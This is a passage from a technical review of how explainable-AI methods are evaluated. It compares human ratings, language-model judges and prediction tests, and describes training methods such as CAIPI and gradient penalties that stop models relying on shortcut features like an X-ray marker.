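The developers see three identical scores, but A needs a colour key, B needs more information and C needs an answer to a different question. If they add detail, they will help B but probably make the explanation even harder for A to read.

Some evidence suggests that people can separate these qualities. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used factor analysis on ratings of seven qualities to find groups that rise and fall together. Three groups accounted for 65.9% of the variation in the ratings. Feasibility, consistency and trust belonged mainly to one group, and understandability mainly to another. For example, an applicant might understand the advice "earn £20,000 more and you will get the loan" but consider it unachievable.

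Even when people are asked about each quality of an explanation separately, their overall impression can determine all their answers, which is known as a halo effect. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for why software had flagged a product review as fake, one that highlighted individual words and one that was a written account. Participants rated both on six qualities, and the written account did better on five, including understandability, satisfaction and persuasiveness. It may have been better in each of these ways, but a halo effect could have produced much the same results.

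Researchers can ask people to explain their scores. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* gave domain experts the adapted System Causability Scale after each round of work, then used their answers to choose interview questions. Interviewers could ask about low scores, and the experts could then describe the problem.

### Lay users, domain experts and developers

In studies that compare "experts" with novices, the experts are often experts in machine learning, who are closer to developers than to radiologists. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, for example, ten novices and ten machine learning experts used explanation tools in software for building models without programming. Across both groups, the median rating was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for the other six items. The novices mostly answered "agree" or "strongly agree", while the experts' answers varied more and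 included some disagreement.

A manufacturing study seems to show the reverse. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about models that predict whether a robot will place a screw correctly. A language model writes the answers using facts from a structured database. Twenty people rated eight answers meant for developers and eight meant for workers on five-point scales for helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length. The researchers had checked the facts beforehand so that the ratings would concern only the presentation.

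Ratings for the developer role were slightly higher and more uniform than those for the worker role. Participants disagreed most about length, and in the worker role the ratings for length fell as the questions became more complex. Participants also said they wanted a short summary first, then the detail. Bayer and colleagues think developers' familiarity with technical terms explains the difference between the roles.

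However, the same 20 people, all with professional experience in AI, gave both sets of ratings, one from their own point of view and the other by imagining a factory worker's. The wider spread may reflect different guesses about what workers want, but determining whether it does would require ratings from real workers.

Researchers can also learn from domain experts without asking for ratings. Kenny and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data and retraining it. Each used one of three dashboards to decide what to change. One dashboard showed the training data and its quality problems, one showed which features the model relied on and the rules that approximated its behaviour, and one combined the two. Those with the combined dashboard produced significantly more accurate models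 than either other group.

This gives developers a practical reason to prefer the combined dashboard, and it doesn't depend on how strictly each clinician uses a scale. But developers can't learn from it whether the clinicians found the dashboard clear, or which part helped. The method suits people who know the subject well enough to spot bad data, so it would not work with the patient in the X-ray case.

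### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now use language models as raters instead. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five who worked at large technology companies said that automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings, and one typically collected them for a small sample and compared them with the automated scores. Several interviewees had trouble interpreting the automated scores, and one said that the system should explain how it arrived at them.

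Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, used only automated judges. They had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the instructions to the language model, and whether it received SHAP scores, LIME scores or neither. Two language models then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance to lay users and relevance to experts.

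Adding SHAP or LIME scores raised the expert rating from 3.78 to about 3.95 and left the lay rating at about 4.3. The choice of language model used to write the explanations mattered far more, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3 3.90. Explanations of a traditional statistical model, which specialists can interpret directly, received the lowest ratings of all when the language models were given no SHAP or LIME scores.

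Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged the explanations, and no lay users or experts rated them. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, and the two models whose explanations scored best came from the same families as the judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce this bias, but averaging can't remove a disadvantage for Llama-3, because neither judge came from its family.

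#### XAI-Arena

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with people. GPT-5.4 took the role of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background, and rated explanations from five methods on eight qualities, using a seven-point scale. Clarity averaged 5.70 and actionability, meaning how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step, averaged 2.89, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

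For the human comparison, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of one prediction about a telecoms customer. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the average human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.693, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. This may not mean that people and the model agree about which explanations are better, because the calculation pools all 32 combinations of explanation and quality. If both give higher scores for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest.

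The results for individual qualities are more informative but very uncertain, because each is based on only four explanations. The model ranked the explanations in the same order as people did for simplicity (1.0), agreed weakly with people on clarity (0.389) and nearly reversed the human order for actionability (−0.894).

The judge was no better as a test of correctness, since its ratings of faithfulness barely correlated (−0.127) with the results of a perturbation test. They correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect higher scores for SHAP than for LIME. The judge's instructions named the explanation method and the type of model, so their reputations may have influenced its ratings.

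The simulated end user was also the harshest of the four roles, whereas the real novices in *Explaining AI Without Code* tended to be more generous than the experts. This is only weak evidence that simulated lay users may be harsher than real ones, because the two studies used different explanations and the difference between the real groups was not statistically significant. It is still a reason to check simulated feedback against that of real lay users before basing a design on it.

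#### Multimodal models as stand-ins for participants

Kenny and colleagues asked 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, to take the place of participants in adapted versions of five earlier studies. They didn't expect the models to reproduce people's exact scores, only to put the explanations in the same order. Their argument is that a rater with a consistent bias can still get the order right, just as a thermometer that always reads too low can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The model is certain to preserve the order of two explanations if

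|error on the first − error on the second| < |human score for the first − human score for the second|

Suppose people give two explanations average scores of 5.2 and 4.7. If an automated rater scores them 1.0 and 0.8 too low, it gives 4.2 and 3.9, which keeps the same order. If it scores them 1.0 and 0.3 too low, it gives 4.2 and 4.4, and the order reverses because the errors differ by 0.7, more than the original gap of 0.5. Automated raters are therefore most reliable when people see a large difference between explanations, but developers need the least help in those cases.

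The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Agreement was highest on the film study by Herlocker and colleagues, at 0.76, although the original materials had been lost and the models rated only six of the 21 explanations. The averages are less precise than they look because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three items and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A score of 0.5 means the model swapped two neighbouring conditions.

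The models did worse on the study of healthcare professionals, where the average was 0.57 and two Claude models scored −0.50. The differences between the dashboards were small in the human study, and some models had difficulty interpreting the information or learning from earlier attempts. In another task, working out people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results.

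They also calculated how many responses a developer would need from a model. A sample of 100 responses recovered 93.4% of the comparisons found in the full set, and a sample of 300 recovered 96.7%. But the full set came from the same model, so extra responses make the model's ranking more stable without bringing it closer to the human ranking or adding the variety of a real group of users.

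## Do high ratings show that people understood the model?

Someone who ticks "agree" beside "I understand how the AI works" is reporting a feeling. Researchers can check whether the person does understand by using forward simulation, the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues ran, with people instead of language models as the observers. In most of the experiments that have measured both ratings and performance, ratings were a poor guide to how well people did. Developers could otherwise rely on ratings, which are much cheaper to collect.

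### Ratings and predictions as explanations get worse

Baer and colleagues needed to know exactly how correct each explanation was. That is impossible with a real model and explainer, so they simulated both. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines, each with a heatmap over part of it, and predicted whether an AI would put the line in Class A or Class B. The researchers had added a bump for Class A or a dip for Class B somewhere on each line. The rest of the line had random bumps and dips of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to tell which one determined the class.

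The heatmap showed people where to look, but they had to work out what to look for from 20 practice cases, where they saw the AI's answer after each prediction. They then made predictions for 20 test cases without seeing the answers. One group's heatmaps were centred on the right stretch of the line. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered that stretch. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

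| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share was 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although nobody in either group got more than 15 of the 20 test cases right. When correctness dropped from 100% to 70%, the amount by which people's average accuracy exceeded guessing fell by more than three-quarters, while the share who said they understood fell by only about a third.

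Even correct heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 test cases right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Across all four groups, 23 people described the AI's rule only in terms of the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realised that they had to examine the line under the heatmap.

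Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, higher ratings were modestly correlated with better predictions, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements they rated. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

In the two lowest groups, the ratings were almost certain to be unrelated to accuracy, because people in these groups barely differed in real understanding. If everyone guesses on 20 cases, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the actual figures were 0.131 and 0.125. The 85% group is better evidence that ratings can fail to show understanding, because some of its members predicted well and others didn't, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to accuracy.

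### Is a slightly wrong explanation good enough?

The 85% group's average accuracy was 0.066 lower than the 100% group's, which is about 1.3 fewer correct answers out of 20. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), but that doesn't show that people can tolerate an explanation that is 15% wrong.

The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, or from about three fewer correct answers in 20 to a third of an answer more. Baer and colleagues had set the threshold for a meaningful difference at a loss of 0.10, or two answers in 20. In a second test, they could not rule out a loss that large (p = 0.206). The slight error may have done no harm, or it may have lowered scores by more than two answers in 20, though a loss much greater than three is unlikely.

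The comparison between 70% and 55% correctness was more conclusive. Accuracy differed by only 0.019, and the second test ruled out a drop of 0.10 or more. But accuracy at 70% correctness was already close to guessing and had little room to fall, so this result doesn't show that people cope well with bad explanations.

The drop from 85% to 70% was statistically significant, at 0.081, but it was only slightly larger than the drop from 100% to 85%, so the experiment can't show where in that range understanding begins to fail.

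### Explanations with no content

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no new information. The term comes from a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people rate useful explanations as more satisfying than placebic ones.

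The study's 189 American participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to collect the most money over their lives. Everyone saw the best ages after each of ten practice scenarios. One group of 63 saw nothing else, another also received placebic explanations, and the third also received "actionable" ones, which gave information that could help with later cases. For a single person with a long life expectancy, the placebic version began "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable version said that people with long lifespans should file later because this increases their monthly payments.

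In ten further scenarios without help, the actionable group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for the group without explanations and 3.05 for the placebic group. The actionable group's errors were significantly smaller than the placebic group's (p = 0.0025), but not than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.073).

The actionable group did earn significantly larger cash bonuses than both other groups. The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter for every year of error and reached zero at four years, so it rewarded close answers but did not penalize larger errors any further. The evidence that actionable explanations are better than empty ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better than no explanation.

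Participants then rated their experience on seven-point scales. The two groups that had received explanations were similarly satisfied with the AI agent. A statistical test ruled out a difference of half a point or more, though only narrowly (p = 0.048). Two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, which may be why the content of the explanations made so little difference.

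The other two ratings covered how well the practice had prepared people and how much the explanations had helped them. Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference between the placebic and actionable groups on either, but they couldn't show that the groups' ratings were equal. So only the agent rating supports the claim that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying.

Empty explanations don't always raise people's ratings. The placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice than the group without explanations, although the researchers had predicted it would be. Earlier results that Shymanski and colleagues review are also mixed. In a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations increased trust as much as real ones did, but in an image classification task, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to significantly different levels of confidence.

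### Choosing between explainers by their ratings

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four explainers for reinforcement learning agents, which are systems that learn from rewards for their actions. The researchers trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' play and picked the goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated each explainer from 1 to 5.

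| What the explainer showed | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar position | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Written description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

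A developer who chose an explainer by its ratings would correctly pick the video. But the description of the next action was rated almost as high, even though its readers did little better than chance, and the reward summary was rated lowest despite having the second-highest accuracy. For each explainer, people who rated it higher for ease or understanding were no more accurate with it than people who rated it lower.

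Many participants were confident in wrong answers. When given the description of the next action, they marked 220 of their 400 answers "confident" or "very confident", but only about 28% of those answers were right. Of the "very confident" answers, only 20.8% were right.

Two of the explainers, the heatmap and the description of the next action, were designed to explain a single move, and an agent might make the same move while pursuing different goals. Their low accuracy is therefore not necessarily a fault. People's confidence is still a problem, because it suggests that many didn't notice that they couldn't answer the question from the explanation.

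### Reading too much into a clear explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They used medical risk models simple enough to read directly, which guaranteed that the explanations were correct. Each of 200 people saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained the answer to only one of the statements.

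For example, a bar chart might show that blood glucose matters most to the model overall. It can't show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, so "cannot infer" is the right response to a statement about that effect.

When the explanation contained the answer, people were right 85% of the time with a plot of how the prediction changes with two features, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree. When the explanation did not contain the answer, they did best with counterfactuals. They were right 39% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

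People rated the plot and the bar chart as the easiest to understand. These ratings matched how well they understood the stated content, but not how well they recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more comprehensible explanations were also more misleading. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often, which supports this conclusion. The comparison with the model itself gives weaker support, because the model was hard to understand and people still read too much into it about as often as they did with the plot and the bar chart.

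People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". The wording of the options may explain part of this difference, since choosing "cannot infer" can feel like admitting ignorance even when it is correct.

A radiologist could make the same mistake with the X-ray heatmap, rating it perfectly clear and concluding that the diagnosis would change if the marker were removed. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's tests suggested that the diagnosis might stay the same.

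### Preferences that change with the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early warning about ratings. Participants looked at photographs of meals while a simulated AI judged whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds and then chose between them.

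In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision. Of these, 62% preferred the similar meals and 58% had more trust in the AI that showed them. In the other experiment, people made their own decisions about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with explanations. There, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% had more trust in the AI that showed those.

In the second experiment, ingredient lists were the more popular explanation but the worse one for catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

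The researchers suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People asked to predict the AI's decision had to study the explanations, so they preferred the ones that showed similar meals, which they found less demanding. People who were making their own decisions could skip the explanation. They may have accepted the AI's advice to avoid checking a list of ingredients, and that more demanding explanation may also have made the AI seem more competent. The experiments didn't test this account directly. If it is right, ratings from a study that makes people examine every explanation may not predict the ratings in a product where people can ignore them.

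These results also show a limit of forward simulation. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), so the prediction test didn't reveal the difference in how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Good predictions don't guarantee that people know the model's rule either. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 23 people did well with fully correct heatmaps, but nine of them named the wrong rule and two named none, although some may have had trouble putting it into words. Baer and colleagues therefore treat prediction as one component of understanding. Prediction is still a more direct test than asking people whether they understood.

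### Why people feel that they understand

One likely cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much more deeply than they do. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially those without expertise in the subject, overestimated how much they had learnt from local explanations. They lowered their ratings after a test of their understanding. Most products collect ratings straight after showing an explanation, when the illusion is probably strongest.

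In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training to find out how such mistakes arise. The participants examined explanations of an AI's score for someone who wanted a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information they needed, they rarely said so. Instead, they made a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that.

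For example, one explanation used curves to show how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied. All nine people used the size or shape of the curves to rank the features by importance to the current score, but the curves don't measure that importance. Seven also assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, when they are only the ones involved in the smallest change that would alter the result.

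Showing people several explanations together didn't reliably correct these beliefs. One participant ranked the features from the curves, saw that a feature importance chart gave the same ranking, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A match like that would make someone more confident in a mistaken method, and probably more satisfied with the explanation too.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot that warns people when an explanation can't show what they want to know, then offers another that can. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

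People can also gain understanding without feeling that they have. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues taught people about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group chose questions from a list and received answers in a chat window, while the other read all the explanations in a single report. The chat group predicted the model's outputs significantly better afterwards (p = 0.004), but did not rate its own understanding significantly higher.

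The best performers in the chat group most often asked what would happen if one feature changed, but both the best and the worst performers rated those answers the least useful. These results need to be replicated because Mindlin and colleagues excluded nearly half of their 200 recruits, mostly as a precaution against inattention, which left 107 people.

### When ratings do track performance

Some ratings do contain information about understanding. In the Social Security experiment, people who felt better prepared by the practice made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). Only satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error. However, Shymanski and colleagues showed participants their errors and bonuses during the test and asked for ratings afterwards, so people who knew they had done well may have credited the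 practice and the explanations.

In the Ms. Pacman experiment, people using the best explainer, the video, were also right more often when they were more confident. They were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident", 49% of those marked "neutral", 56% of those marked "confident" and 60% of those marked "very confident". Towers and colleagues found no such pattern for the other three explainers.

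Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports that people gave higher ratings to written reasoning when other models given that reasoning answered more consistently and accurately. The comparison covered only four combinations of models, and it measured how useful the reasoning was to other models, not whether human readers understood it.

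In both the heatmap and Ms. Pacman experiments, people's self-assessments were most informative when the explanation was good enough for a fair number of them to succeed. Ratings are therefore hard to use as a test of the explanation, because developers would need to know it was good before they could rely on the ratings. It makes more sense to test the explainer's correctness by computation first and collect ratings only if it passes. Even with perfect heatmaps, Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, which are too weak to show whether a particular person has understood.

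Ratings may also be more informative when they come from experts in the subject, who can compare an explanation with what they already know. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence for this, but none of their own participants had such expertise, so their results may not apply to radiologists.

### When satisfaction is the right thing to measure

Sometimes developers want to know about the user's experience, such as whether an explanation is too long, whether its tone is upsetting or whether people would like to see it again. They have to ask users, because a prediction test can't answer these questions. In the X-ray case, only the patient can say whether the heatmap addressed their worries.

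Satisfaction also matters because an explanation can't help people who ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues note that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations and follow its advice. They recommend using these ratings alongside measures of performance. If two explanations lead to equally good predictions and decisions, for example, it makes sense to choose the one people prefer.

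High ratings are harder to judge when an explanation is meant to reassure. A hospital might reasonably want patients to feel informed, but a placebic explanation, which gives no real information, could make them feel that way too. High satisfaction is a good result only if the explanation is correct and patients don't need to act on something they haven't understood.

For users who need to understand the model, developers could add a short prediction question to the rating form. After rating the heatmap, the radiologist could predict what the classifier would report if the marker were covered. The software would then cover the marker and run the classifier again. A wrong prediction alongside a high rating would show both the developers and the radiologist that the heatmap had left a false impression.

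## What can a model learn from "right answer, wrong reason"?

When the radiologist accepts the diagnosis of pneumonia but rejects the heatmap over the marker, the developers get one judgment about the output and another about the reason. Each can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations.

| Output | Reason | Name | In the X-ray case | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
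| Accept | Accept | Full acceptance | Pneumonia, with the cloudy lung highlighted | The label is right, and so is the evidence |
| Accept | Reject | Weak acceptance | Pneumonia, with the marker highlighted | The label is right, but the marker should not count |
| Reject | Accept | Weak rejection | A cloudy patch is highlighted, but it is an old scar | This was a fair place to look, but the label is wrong |
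| Reject | Reject | Full rejection | The lungs are healthy, and the marker is highlighted | The label is wrong, and the marker should not count |

Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed explanatory interactive learning as a framework in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, but the cases they list don't include weak rejection. They assume that if a prediction is wrong, the reason for it must be wrong too. That makes sense if the reason includes every step from evidence to diagnosis. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the input influenced the prediction, and a model can use the right parts and still interpret them incorrectly.

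### Do ratings of the reason add anything to the labels?

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model could learn from people's ratings of its explanations. They used active learning, in which the model selects the cases where its predictions are least certain for a person to label. The task was to judge from census data, such as age, education and occupation, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year.

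The 36 participants, recruited online, were split into three groups of 12. One group only labelled cases. Another saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced the prediction, and rated this rationale. Everyone judged 20 cases chosen by a model that had started with two labelled examples, and 20 chosen by a model that had learnt from 200 more.

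The third group rated the rationale higher when the prediction was correct than when it was incorrect (F(1,11) = 14.38, p < 0.01). This result is of limited use because the ratings may only repeat the correctness labels. The same people had already said whether they thought each prediction was correct, and someone who thinks a prediction is wrong will probably give its rationale a low rating too.

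Ghai and colleagues therefore looked separately at the predictions that people had rejected. If people rated the rationale higher when they rejected a prediction by mistake, a high rating could signal that the new label was less reliable. Ratings were higher for mistaken rejections, but not significantly so (p = 0.10). Among accepted predictions, the ratings did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect, but it provides little evidence that the ratings added anything to the labels.

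However, this analysis only tests whether ratings can reveal wrong labels. Weak acceptance is most useful when the label is right but the model has relied on something like the X-ray marker. Census records can't show whether a rationale was sound, so the study doesn't measure how well people spot bad reasons behind right labels.

The ratings also could not improve the model, because the software retrained it on the labels alone. Twenty labels raised the early model's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points in the group with explanations, 11.7 points in the group with predictions only, and 13.7 points in the group with neither. These differences were not significant.

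Seeing the explanation along with the prediction, rather than the prediction alone, helped people who had done well in a practice round label more accurately. It made people who had done badly less accurate, and they more often accepted wrong predictions. A system that collects verdicts from people who know little about the subject could therefore train the model on the model's own mistakes.

### Turning a correction into training examples

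To learn from weak acceptance, the model needs some form of training that uses the verdict on the reason. Teso and Kersting designed a method called CAIPI, which turns a correction into new training examples. In the X-ray case, it would work like this:

1. The software trains the model on the X-rays that already have labels.
2. It picks an unlabelled X-ray, usually one that the model is unsure about.
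3. The model predicts a diagnosis, and LIME highlights the parts of the image that contributed most.
4. The radiologist checks both. If the diagnosis is wrong, the radiologist supplies the right one. If the diagnosis is right but the reason is wrong, the radiologist marks the highlighted parts that should not matter.
5. For each marked part, the software makes a few copies of the X-ray in which that part is different but the label is the same.
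6. The software adds the labelled X-ray and the altered copies to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

A setting called c determines how many copies the software makes for each marked part. If the radiologist marks two parts and c is 3, the software makes six copies. In each copy, it can fill the marked part with random values, switch it to an alternative value, or replace it with the same part of another training example with the same label. The last option would work badly here, because most of the other pneumonia X-rays probably have the marker too.

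A small example shows why the copies help. Suppose a classifier scores each X-ray as a × lung + b × marker, where "lung" is +1 if the lung is cloudy and −1 if it is clear, and "marker" is +1 if the marker is present and −1 if it is absent. In the training data, every pneumonia X-ray has a cloudy lung and a marker, and every healthy one has neither. Training finds the smallest weights that give each pneumonia X-ray a score of at least 1 and each healthy one a score of at most −1. These weights are a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the classifier relies equally on the lung and the marker.

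The radiologist then says that the marker is irrelevant, and the software adds a copy of a pneumonia X-ray with the marker removed. With the old weights, this copy scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is too low. The smallest weights that work for all the X-rays are now a = 1 and b = 0, so the classifier ignores the marker.

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing. They added a small grey patch to a corner of each picture. In the training pictures the shade of the patch matched the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. With one altered copy of each training picture it reached 82%, and with five copies it reached 86%.

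Software, rather than a person, made these corrections. It altered the patch in every training picture, as if a user had corrected tens of thousands of pictures without a mistake. The result shows that the copies work when the corrections are perfect and plentiful, but a busy radiologist might correct only a few dozen X-rays and miss some of the irrelevant parts.

The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. In another test, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and simulated corrections favoured one of them. The corrections steered a classifier designed to use few features towards that rule, but had little effect on a similar classifier that tends to spread its weights over many features.

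### Penalising the marked features

Developers can also change the training objective and leave the data alone. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, j, k | One training example, one input feature (such as a pixel) and one class (such as pneumonia) |
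| Σ | Add up over all examples, features, classes or weights |
| xₙⱼ | The value of feature j in example n |
| yₙₖ | 1 if k is the correct class for example n, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The probability that the model gives to class k for example n |
| Aₙⱼ | 1 if a person marked feature j as irrelevant in example n, otherwise 0 |
| ∂/∂xₙⱼ | The gradient, or how fast the quantity after it changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly |
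| θᵢ | One of the model's learnt weights |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Settings for how much the second and third parts of the loss count |

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The second part penalises the model if its output is sensitive to a feature that somebody marked as irrelevant. The third part discourages large weights, a common practice in machine learning that is unrelated to explanations.

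Suppose the model gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, which is the correct diagnosis, and the radiologist has marked one pixel of the marker. The first part of the loss is −log 0.90 = 0.105. If the gradient at the marked pixel is 0.02 and λ₁ is 1,000, the second part is 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.400, for a total of 0.505. Now suppose that different weights would reduce the gradient to 0.005 but also lower the probability to 0.85. The total would be 0.163 + 0.025 = 0.188. Training would prefer these weights, even though the model is slightly less confident in the right answer. (The example leaves out the third part.)

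Ross and colleagues chose to penalise irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. Even an important pixel can have a small gradient when the input is far from the model's decision boundary.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit only in the training images. Without the penalty, a neural network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

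The penalty can work when only some examples are marked. On a simpler set of artificial images, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked examples were enough when every small batch of training data included some of them.

However, λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers usually choose such settings by checking the model's accuracy on data held back from training. If those data contain the same misleading marker, this check will favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

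CAIPI's altered copies work with any type of model, but someone has to decide how to alter an image sensibly, and the copies take up storage. The penalty avoids both problems but requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network. A benchmark of several correction methods, cited in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, found that none was best on every test.

### Does the model change, or only its explanations?

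A penalty on explanations should change the model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour correctly. But the training could also produce a model that has better-looking heatmaps and still uses the marker.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by placing small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adding a shortcut to the training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually accompanied one type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They compared methods that changed the training images with methods that changed the explanations. One method that changed the images also trained the model on copies that showed only the clothing. One that changed the explanations penalised the model when its explanation gave importance to anything outside the clothing, much as Ross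 and colleagues had done.

Changing the images improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points and made the models rely more on the clothing. Changing the explanations improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points but increased the clothing's importance in the explanations by up to 14 points. So the second type of method mostly made the explanations more plausible. Neither type reliably made them more correct in perturbation tests.

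These results came from artificial images in which the researchers knew exactly where the clothing was. The gains were largest when the shortcut was strong and easy to separate from the clothing. Training on the clothing alone helped much less with the tint, because the tint covered the clothing too. In the X-ray case, software could cut out a marker in the corner but not a difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners.

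Some models that became more accurate on images without the shortcut became less accurate on images where it still worked. Developers should expect this drop when a model stops using a helpful but misleading cue, but it could lead them to undo a good correction. For example, if a hospital tests the corrected classifier on its own X-rays, where the marker still predicts pneumonia, the classifier may appear to have got worse.

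*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising a model for wrong reasons does not necessarily teach it the right ones. A classifier that can't use the marker might switch to the text in another corner, and the radiologist would have to find and mark each new shortcut. The paper therefore recommends having people mark what the model should use instead. It also recommends that developers remove shortcuts they already know about from the data.

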